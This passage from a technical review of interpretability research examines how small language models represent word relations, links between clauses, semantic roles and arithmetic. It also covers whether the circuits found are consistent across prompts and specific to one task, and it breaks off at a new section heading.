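| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Part to whole (leg to body) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Whole to part (body to leg) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Even the best scores are low. The models separate related from unrelated words better than they separate one relation from another, and they represent synonymy especially poorly. The synonymy result is a problem for the traditional theory that words with similar contexts have similar meanings, because synonyms should then be the easiest pairs to recognise.

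Cao and colleagues suggest that learning from contexts teaches a model more about which words are related, such as "leg" and "body", than about which words mean the same thing. They cite an earlier test by Marcos Garcia that used sentences such as "We're going to the airport by coach". "Bus" and "bicycle" would also fit there, but only "bus" means the same as "coach". BERT, an older model of the same type as ModernBERT, placed the synonyms closer together than the words with different meanings in fewer than half of such cases. Synonymy was also harder because Cao and colleagues left out pairs that are forms of one word, such as "bird" and "birds". Their explanation about contexts is plausible, but they did not test it by changing a model's training data.

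For antonymy, they propose a different reason. Whether two words count as opposites depends on the words themselves as well as their meanings, and fastText, which ignores context, did best on this relation. However, the dataset contained only 137 pairs of antonymous senses, compared with 3,571 for hypernymy, so the probe had far fewer examples to learn from.

Both studies find that synonymy is hard to read from the models and that the models represent the direction of a relation poorly. Cao and colleagues tested direction by swapping the words in each pair and counting the pair as correct only if the probe got both orders right. After subtracting the random probe's score, no model scored above 0.18 on any relation. The studies disagree on antonymy, which was the easiest relation for Diera and Scherp and among the hardest for Cao and colleagues.

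Differences in method could account for this. Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence, which lets the model compute the relation between them, and they included verbs and adjectives. Cao and colleagues compared two vectors that the model had computed independently, used only nouns and took most of their results from the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model tested in both studies, so they cannot settle how well a small model represents antonymy. Both studies measured only what a probe can read.

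### Cause and contrast

Researchers have found circuits that affect the model's output for links between clauses, but they first had to turn the task into a multiple-choice question. In *Discursive Circuits*, the prompt offers two continuations, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and asks the model to complete "Bob is hungry, so". Replacing "so" with "but" changes the correct choice, which gives a pair of prompts for patching.

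The researchers built such pairs for 13 relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the links between clauses. The relations include reason, result, contrast and order in time. One continuation came from the original text, and GPT-4o-mini, a larger language model, wrote the other. GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) could follow the instructions only after further training on the task. It then chose correctly about 80% of the time.

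The researchers scored the model's edges with edge attribution patching. To test a circuit, they ran the "but" prompt and replaced the values on the circuit's edges with those from the "so" run. About 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections, were enough to bring the preference for the canteen visit to about 90% of its strength on the "so" prompt. Random edges had almost no effect until more than 1,000 were used. The circuit for indirect object identification levelled off at about 50%, but it did as well as or better than the discourse circuits on two of the simpler relations, those signalled by "and" and "in other words".

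The circuits for any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges. When the researchers applied each circuit to the other 12 relations, a larger overlap did not lead to better performance (correlation -0.007), perhaps because the overlaps varied so little. They also merged the circuits within broad groups, such as comparison and time. With about 300 edges, a group's merged circuit worked as well as the separate ones, but the 137 edges common to all 13 relations did worse. The model therefore seems to have some components that serve a family of relations, such as those involving contrast, but no single circuit for every link between clauses.

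The circuits also transferred to three other collections, two of which label relations according to different theories. With about 200 edges, circuits from the Penn Discourse Treebank performed almost as well as circuits found on the new texts. Transfer was weakest on a set of chat messages from players of the board game Catan, where circuits with 100 edges reached only 50% faithfulness.

This is good evidence that a few hundred edges can control the choice, but less clear evidence about how GPT-2 Medium normally processes "so" and "but", because the additional training may have created part of the circuit. The prompt also contains both possible answers, so the model has to select one and copy it, much as it does in indirect object identification. The circuit might not be enough for a model that writes its own continuation, which has to produce a consequence or a contrast from the first clause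 alone.

The 200 edges also need interpreting, so the researchers found separate circuits for five features of language, including synonymy, antonymy and negation, and counted the edges these shared with the discourse circuits. The discourse circuits overlapped most with the circuit for modality (possibility and necessity), and more with synonymy than with antonymy. Edges that belonged only to the discourse circuits ran mainly between the middle and later layers. The shared edges suggest where the model might reuse its knowledge of word meanings, but they don't show what information passes along them.

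### Who did what to whom

Within a single clause, a model has to track semantic roles, such as the place where something happens or the tool someone uses. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) searched for circuits for eight roles in Pythia models of 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters and in Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt is "The courier delivered the package to the", which the model should complete with a destination, such as "office". The corrupted version replaces "to the" with "with the", so the completion should be an instrument, such as "truck". The courier and the package are the same in both prompts, so patching cannot reveal the parts of the model that track who acted and what the action affected.

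Aljaafari and colleagues used EAP-IG to select the top 200 edges for each role. They describe the resulting circuits in Pythia-1B as highly localised, with the 20 most important components accounting for 89% to 92% of the attribution. But after this selection, the four circuits they discuss in most detail contain only 31 to 36 components each, so 20 components would account for 56% to 65% of the attribution even if it were spread evenly. Each of these circuits also includes more than a fifth of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks.

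The circuits also reproduced only part of the behaviour. Faithfulness was about 0.64 for instruments and 0.78 for locations, below the 0.85 that other researchers often require. These figures changed little (to 0.66 and 0.73) when Aljaafari and colleagues reworded the prompts, for example by changing "with the" to "using the", so the circuits are not tied to one preposition.

The evidence on when the circuits formed is harder to interpret. Aljaafari and colleagues tracked Pythia-1B over 143,000 training steps and found that the circuits' structure changed gradually, even while their faithfulness rose and fell sharply. The set of important components settled by step 128 for instruments and locations, step 5,000 for times and step 50,000 for beneficiaries (the people for whom someone does something).

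They also report that the model came to depend on the instrument circuit by step 32 and on the location circuit by step 128. These dates are hard to believe, because the model had read only about 67 million tokens by step 32, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that name movers appeared in Pythia models only after 2 to 8 billion. The same test gave step 0, before any training, for the "goal" role in Pythia-1B and for instruments in Pythia-14M, so it evidently responds to something other than a working circuit.

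To compare models, Aljaafari and colleagues took the top 30 components and top 30 edges for each role and calculated the Jaccard index.

| Models compared | Shared components | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B | 0.51 | 0.14 |

They conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. The overlap in components probably exaggerates the similarity. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and 6 MLP blocks, so its top 30 components are roughly the whole model. Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B have 16 MLP blocks each, and these blocks make up most of the simplified circuit diagrams for Pythia-1B. Two 30-component circuits that shared all 16 blocks but no heads would have an overlap index of 16/44, or 0.36. Heads are also hard to match between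 models, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

Aljaafari and colleagues emphasise that different roles use largely different components in Pythia-1B. But heads 12.2 and 14.5 each appear in at least seven of the eight circuits, which suggests that they do something more general than identify a tool or a place. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that these heads combine information shortly before the output and that some earlier heads detect cues such as "with the". They inferred these functions from diagrams of the connections and did not test them on individual heads.

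## Why arithmetic often shows no clear circuit

Several studies of addition have found sets of parts that matter for a sum such as 36 + 59, and GPT-2 Small has a compact circuit for a different numerical task, greater-than. The claim that arithmetic has no clear circuit has better support if it means that the parts do not together carry out one procedure, such as the column addition that children learn at school, though researchers who examined the same models disagree about this.

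Most of the detailed evidence comes from models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, which are above this report's limit for small models. The main exceptions are Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and Llama 3.2 3B.

### Where the answer appears

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched whole attention and MLP blocks while four models answered questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the blocks with large effects were the first MLP block at the two numbers and, at the last token, the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20 of 28.

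A late MLP block could matter because it carries the two numbers or because it carries their sum. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues also patched between questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a block that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but patching one that carries only the sum should have almost none, because the sum is 32 in both runs. The table shows what percentage of the MLP blocks' total effect (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from the second half of the network at the last token.

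| Model | Answers differ | Answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat (LLaMA 7B with extra arithmetic training) | 33.5 | 7.4 |

The late MLP blocks therefore seem to produce the answer, and the one small model behaves like the larger ones. They also matter more for calculation than for other tasks. In GPT-J, they accounted for only 8.7% of the effect when the model had to pick out a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Stolfo and colleagues then listed the 400 most important neurons in layer 19 for each task. Sums in digits and sums in words shared half of these neurons, while sums and facts shared about 10%, the overlap expected by chance.

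### Many small rules

Knowing where the answer appears does not explain how the MLP blocks compute it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons inside these blocks in four models of 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and kept only those the model answered correctly. For each of the four basic operations, they took 100 prompts and patched each head and MLP block with values from another random prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

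The resulting circuit contains the first MLP block, a few attention heads and the MLP blocks of the middle and late layers. Each head copies a number or the operator to the last token, where the later MLP blocks produce the answer. With the rest of the model's activations set to their averages over arithmetic prompts, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Mean ablation may overstate faithfulness somewhat, but the result is strong evidence that researchers can find the important parts.

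The 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 later MLP blocks, about 1.5% of each block, were enough to keep faithfulness high. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation, and roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons were unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt and found that many followed a simple rule, or heuristic. Some were active when the first number was even, others when the answer fell within a certain range. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

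A simplified example with three invented neurons shows how such rules could produce 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number between 150 and 180. Another adds 2 to every number that ends in 8. Together they add 4 to 158, 168 and 178, more than to any other number. The third neuron adds 1 to every number between 140 and 165, so 158 has the highest total, 5. None of these neurons subtracts 68 from 226, and none can determine the answer alone.

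If the neuron for 150 to 180 is missing, 148 and 158 tie at 3, so the model might answer 148. A real model has many overlapping rules, so losing one kind should do less damage. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types by comparing the prompts that activated each neuron with the prompts that a given rule covers. They assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by the rule by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts.

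Switching off several types of neurons together had a much larger effect. For each prompt, Nikankin and colleagues used the two numbers and the right answer to predict which neurons would matter. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that followed unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer left almost no correct answers at any stage of training from 23,000 to 143,000 steps. The model therefore does not seem to have switched methods during training.

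The rules also partly explain Llama 3 8B's mistakes. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from too few rules covering a prompt. But the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong. The difference was small, so other causes are likely.

These experiments are the best evidence that the parts do not form one procedure. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the rule types by looking at plots, and they point out that people may impose their own categories on a model. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could implement an isolated rule or be part of a more regular system for handling last digits.

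### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for such a system in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and proposed that the model represents a number a by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. The circle for T = 10 works like a clock face with ten marks, where the hand shows the last digit, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position. The circle for T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. For T = 100, the hand goes round once as the number rises from 0 to 99, so its position shows the number's overall size. Combining a circle with the straight-line value a gives a spiral, or helix.

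With numbers in this form, the model could add them by turning the hands. To add 59 to 36 on the ten-mark face, it would start at 6 and move nine marks, which ends at 5. On the face with 100 marks, it would start at 36 and move 59 marks to 95. The corresponding formula is

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

with a similar one for the sine. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm and had earlier proposed it for one-layer transformers that learn addition with wraparound, as on a clock.

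To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the nine-value formula to GPT-J's internal vectors for the first number. They then ran a prompt with a different first number and patched in either the original number's real vector or its fitted version. The table shows how much each patch raised the logit of the original answer. For comparison, they also used a polynomial and the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, regardless of what those directions represent.

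| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserved most of what the model used. For division, multiplication and the equation, it did worse than the nine main directions, so the model's representation of numbers must have some structure that the helix does not capture. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, which makes it unlikely that the helix works only because its formula can fit anything.

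Kantamneni and Tegmark also identified which parts of GPT-J are involved in addition. Of its 448 attention heads, 20 produced about 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those from layer 19 onwards convert it into scores for the answer. About 1% of the model's neurons (4,587) were enough to complete 80% of the prompts.

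Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the MLP blocks take in helices for 36 and 59 and produce a helix for 95, but they could not isolate the crucial step, in which the blocks combine the two inputs. The trigonometric formula is a hypothesis about how the blocks do this. The helix for the sum also had a smaller causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama's different type of MLP block is responsible, and they accept that a model may combine rotation with other methods.

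### Rough size and last digit

An earlier study by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found similar patterns in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. They trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new ones right. They then measured how each attention and MLP block changed the scores of all possible answers, and used Fourier analysis to break these changes into waves. A slow wave raises the scores of a broad range of neighbouring numbers, while a fast wave with period 2 raises those of every even number or every odd one. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

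For 15 + 93, slow waves favour numbers near 108, and fast waves pick out the exact answer among them. Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of wave at a time from the blocks' outputs.

| Blocks | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this account. Without slow waves in the MLP blocks, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention blocks, it missed by less than 6. The two halves of the calculation fail separately, which is good causal evidence for the account in a model of 1.5 billion parameters. But the extra training may have shaped the model's method. Phi-2, which received only four worked examples in the prompt, had waves of similar periods, and 73% of its errors were multiples of 10. However,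 Zhou and colleagues did not report removing the waves from Phi-2.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a comparable division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these influenced one another on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 plus a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results identify the answer as 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

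Lindsey and colleagues compare the feature for adding 6 and 9 to an entry in a memorised addition table. The feature was also active in academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of publication by adding the journal's volume number to the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the feature also has a causal role outside plain sums. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but the traced paths contain no such step.

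The traced paths are simplified. The replacement features reproduce the model imperfectly, the method does not explain the attention patterns, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the paths traced for this one sum are the most readable account of arithmetic in any of these models.

### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition for problems about months and weekdays, instead of counting forward on a circle of twelve months or seven days. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents the sum with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and not with a period of 12.

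Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions in the model's vectors that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They trained the search separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In all four tasks, the two inputs were available at the last token just before the MLP block of layer 18, and the answer appeared just after that block.

Feucht and colleagues then copied the answer from one task to another. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model say "February". Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Patching also worked in reverse, where a question about six months after August made the model answer an addition prompt with 14. More than 60% of these reverse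 patches gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The transfer is persuasive because the researchers had not trained the directions to work across tasks.

They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP block, that take part in all four tasks. The neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. This is close to a compact circuit for addition, though the model is twice the size of the largest small ones. Changing the sum along the directions for each period required a tenfold amplification, so the later layers may also use other information.

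*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on statements such as "between January 13 and March 13 is the same time as between May 13 and". The model must infer the two-month gap, then apply it to May. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the part of the vector that depends jointly on January and March sharply reduced accuracy. In later layers, deleting the part that depends on all three months had this effect instead. The paper reports the same results in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors also represented the gap between March and May in an orderly way, but deleting that information had little effect. The experiments show an order of steps in a small model, but they do not identify the neurons involved or test decimal addition.

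### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers describe the same calculation at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, Nikankin and colleagues describe when individual neurons activate, and Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting scores. A neuron for answers ending in 8 could read from the ten-mark circle and contribute to a wave with period 10, and a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could contribute to a slow wave. The clusters that Feucht and colleagues found fit both the neuron and circle descriptions, since each neuron responds to a simple pattern and the cluster as a whole computes the sum on one circle.

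Researchers disagree about whether the neurons in the MLP blocks jointly carry out one general method, the trigonometric formula, or apply separately memorised rules that together cover most sums, as Nikankin and colleagues argue. Finding many neurons with simple patterns does not settle this, because a network may need many neurons to approximate one formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a one-layer model in which the MLP block approximates a similar trigonometric step by numerical integration, which adds up many small contributions. Nobody has isolated an equivalent step in a full language model.

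The studies also differ on which parts compute the last digit. In GPT-2 XL, removing fast waves from attention caused most of the drop in performance, whereas in GPT-J the MLP blocks appear to build the sum. This may be because some late heads only pass on a result. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five such heads in GPT-J, which take the sum from earlier MLP blocks and write it to the output. Differences between the models, or the extra training of GPT-2 XL, could also be the reason.

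These models most likely add using shared, periodic representations of numbers and many neurons that each narrow down the answer. No study found column addition, in which digits are carried from one column to the next. Researchers can find important parts of the computation and often describe them, but they only partly understand how these parts combine two numbers. The full accounts of heuristics and rotation come only from models with at least 6 billion parameters, so they are hypotheses about smaller models. In models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, researchers searching for addition circuits have mostly studied how stable and specific the circuits are.

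### When the model cannot do the task

A search may find no clear circuit because the model has not learned the calculation. Stolfo and colleagues tested questions about three numbers, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others, and GPT-J got fewer than 10% right. In Pythia 2.8B, the late MLP blocks at the last token accounted for 13.5% of the total MLP effect on these questions, compared with 43.2% for two-number questions. After further training raised Pythia's accuracy on three-number questions to about 40%, that share rose to 24.7%, and the cluster of important middle and late blocks appeared.

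Very small models may lack suitable representations of numbers. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small from random weights on addition alone, it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five training runs. So 124 million parameters are enough for this kind of addition, and the limit came from how the model learned to represent numbers when trained from scratch. The experiment is weaker evidence of what the ordinary GPT-2 Small can do after general training.

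A model may do the calculation correctly even when it answers wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied its internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added the numbers but could not turn the result into a month. Dropping the prompts a model gets wrong makes a circuit easier to interpret, but it also hides such failures.

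### How the tokenizer splits numbers

The models in the accounts above mostly handle numbers as whole tokens. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999. These models predict the entire answer to 36 + 59 as one token, 95, so a neuron that promotes every number ending in 5 is useful.

Gemma 2 models split numbers into digits, so answering 36 + 59 takes two predictions, first the 9 and then the 5. A rule about the last digit doesn't directly help with the 9. The last digits still affect it, because 6 + 9 carries a 1 that raises the first digit from 8 to 9. In 36 + 53, nothing carries and the first digit is 8. A circuit search that scores only the next token would therefore capture how the model gets the first digit and could miss the parts that produce the second.

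Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. This is an important gap for research on small models, because Gemma-2-2B, one of the most popular, splits numbers into digits. A little evidence suggests that the broad layout is similar in such models. The original LLaMA 7B also splits numbers into digits, and Stolfo and colleagues found that its late MLP blocks mattered about as much as in the other models they tested. But they had to restrict that test to single-digit answers, so the model never had to produce several digits in the right order.

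### Many neurons and parallel paths

A search that treats each MLP block as a single part can find the right blocks without explaining the calculation, because it doesn't show which neurons inside them matter. In Llama 3 8B, the answer depends on about 200 neurons in each of 16 blocks, and different operations use partly different neurons. Testing neurons one at a time can miss them too, because each contributes little and removing one may change nothing. These neurons are a small share of the total, but there are still far too many to read as a diagram.

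Averaging over prompts makes the rules harder to detect. If every answer from 0 to 999 were equally common, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would matter on about 3% of prompts. Suppose it raises the right answer's logit by 1.0 on those prompts and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.03, so a neuron that adds 0.05 on every prompt would rank above it. The circuit would contain generally useful neurons and omit some of the rules that determine particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues caused much more damage when they chose neurons to suit each prompt, which fits this explanation.

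When a model uses parallel paths, the circuit a researcher finds also depends on which wrong answer is compared with the right one. Suppose a model works out 36 + 59 with one path for rough size and another for the last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do. If the metric compares 95 with 85, the last-digit path supports both answers equally and appears irrelevant, because both end in 5. The rough-size path appears irrelevant if the metric compares 95 with 94, since both are close to the rough estimate of 92. A random wrong answer usually differs in both size and last digit, so the search would find both paths but mix them into one circuit. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by removing the slow and fast waves separately, since each removal causes a different kind of error.

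Of the four explanations, the model's inability to do the task and the large number of neurons involved have the most direct experimental support. The effect of splitting numbers into digits is largely untested. Parallel paths clearly exist in some models, but the studies above did not measure how often averaging over them makes a circuit search fail.

### The same sum in words

A model with a general addition circuit should use it for both "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (September 2026), using 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The five small ones were Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Gemma 2 2B. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, written as numerals or in English, Spanish or Italian words.

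For each model and format, de Varda and colleagues used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP units. Their corrupted prompts swapped plus and minus signs, so 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. They measured the model's preference between its own answers to the two prompts, right or wrong, so they could search even when the model usually failed. The overlap in the table is the average Jaccard index between a format's circuit and the same model's circuit for numerals. The last column gives the correlation between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models.

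| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeral circuit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 is far above the 0.005 expected for two random selections of 1% of units, but it means that the two circuits share only roughly a quarter of their units. The models with more overlap tended to do better on sums in English and Spanish.

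The same relation held for individual problems. In 12 of the 13 models, the numeral circuit contributed more to English sums that the model got right than to those it got wrong. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and still often wrong when it contributed a lot. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that a model can complete the addition and then fail at a later step. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted success about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

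These results suggest that part of the circuit for numerals does general arithmetic, including in small models. They do not show that low overlap causes the errors, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also activate a less consistent set of units. Swapping the sign leaves the numbers unchanged, so the search would miss units that represent only "44" or "22". De Varda and colleagues stress that they cannot tell which procedure the shared units carry out, so the overlap could equally reflect rotation or a collection of heuristics.

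## Whether a circuit holds for every prompt and belongs to one task

De Varda and colleagues found that a model's circuit for sums written in digits shares only some of its units with the circuit for the same sums written in words. Sceptics make the stronger claim that the circuit a search returns often changes from prompt to prompt and matters about as much to unrelated tasks as to the task it was found for. If they are right, what gets called "the circuit for addition" reflects the search more than the model.

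### Reuse, necessity and specificity

In May 2026, Li and Subramani tested both complaints on six tasks. Three were two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true) =") and indirect object identification. The other three used multiple-choice questions. One asked about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and two asked about school science, using the easy and hard parts of the ARC collection. They ran the tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and on Qwen3 4B.

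For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every component and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit S consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Consistency is then

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i and the vertical bars count components. A prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 components. If 21 of them belong to S, the reuse for that prompt is 21/24, or 0.875.

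To measure necessity, Li and Subramani switched off S and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size, drawn from outside S:

necessity = (accuracy with the random set off − accuracy with S off) / accuracy of the intact model.

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy drop with the task's own circuit off − average drop with each other circuit off.

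Suppose switching off the addition circuit lowers accuracy on sums by 96 percentage points, and switching off another task's circuit lowers it by 95 points on average. With a gap of only 1 point, we learn almost nothing from the circuit about addition in particular.

Li and Subramani repeated the tests with individual MLP neurons as the units and scored them with both EAP-IG and RelP. The table combines the results from all five models.

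| Units and search method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Neither components nor neurons give a circuit that is both consistent across prompts and specific to one task. Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons that recur make up only a small part of each prompt's circuit. Replacing the missing parts with average values instead of zeros led to the same conclusion, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and 36.1 for EAP-IG neurons.

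Li and Subramani tested sparse-autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, and the results were similar to those for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition.

### Differences between the tasks

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The circuits for addition and the multiple-choice questions were clearly necessary. The circuit for Boolean logic was barely necessary, though its components recurred often. Weak model performance is a likely reason, since four of the five models answered only 57% to 72% of the Boolean prompts correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

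For indirect object identification, switching off the neurons that recurred across prompts left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with features in Gemma 2 2B, which still named the right person every time without the 256 recurring features. But when they switched off the top features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit that includes only recurring features can therefore leave out the part of the computation that researchers most want to explain.

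The three multiple-choice tasks are also narrower than their names suggest. Their corrupted prompts only change the order of the answers, so the search will mainly find parts of the model that select a letter. None of the six tasks isolates a stored relation such as country to capital, so these results don't directly contradict Deng and colleagues' finding of consistent country modules in Gemma 2 2B.

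### Why circuits of components overlap

EAP-IG heavily favours MLP blocks, especially in the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, an average prompt's circuit contains 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two circuits with at least 20 of these blocks must share at least 14. It is also unsurprising that a model fails at every task when most of its MLP blocks are off.

The same imbalance makes the necessity scores hard to interpret. The random set is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but only a few blocks remain outside the circuit. Some of the measured necessity may come from the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads.

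The specificity gap was about 13 points in the Gemma models, where RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, and close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. Heavy reliance on MLP blocks therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it.

In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head, 4.10, gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, which is common in heads that have no useful information to move. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for each task. These 17 components seem to be general-purpose, although Li and Subramani did not examine what the MLP blocks do.

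They then separated the components that two tasks' circuits share from those that belong to only one, using a stricter definition that required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit. Switching off the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Switching off the components found only in addition's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. So even whole components can be fairly specific to a task when the task is arithmetic.

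Overlap between the circuits for two tasks is evidence of a shared method only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks. Earlier researchers saw shared components as a good sign. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that the circuits in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. A shared method is plausible there because both tasks require picking an item from the prompt. But Li and Subramani also found heavy overlap between addition and science questions.

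### Low reuse among neurons

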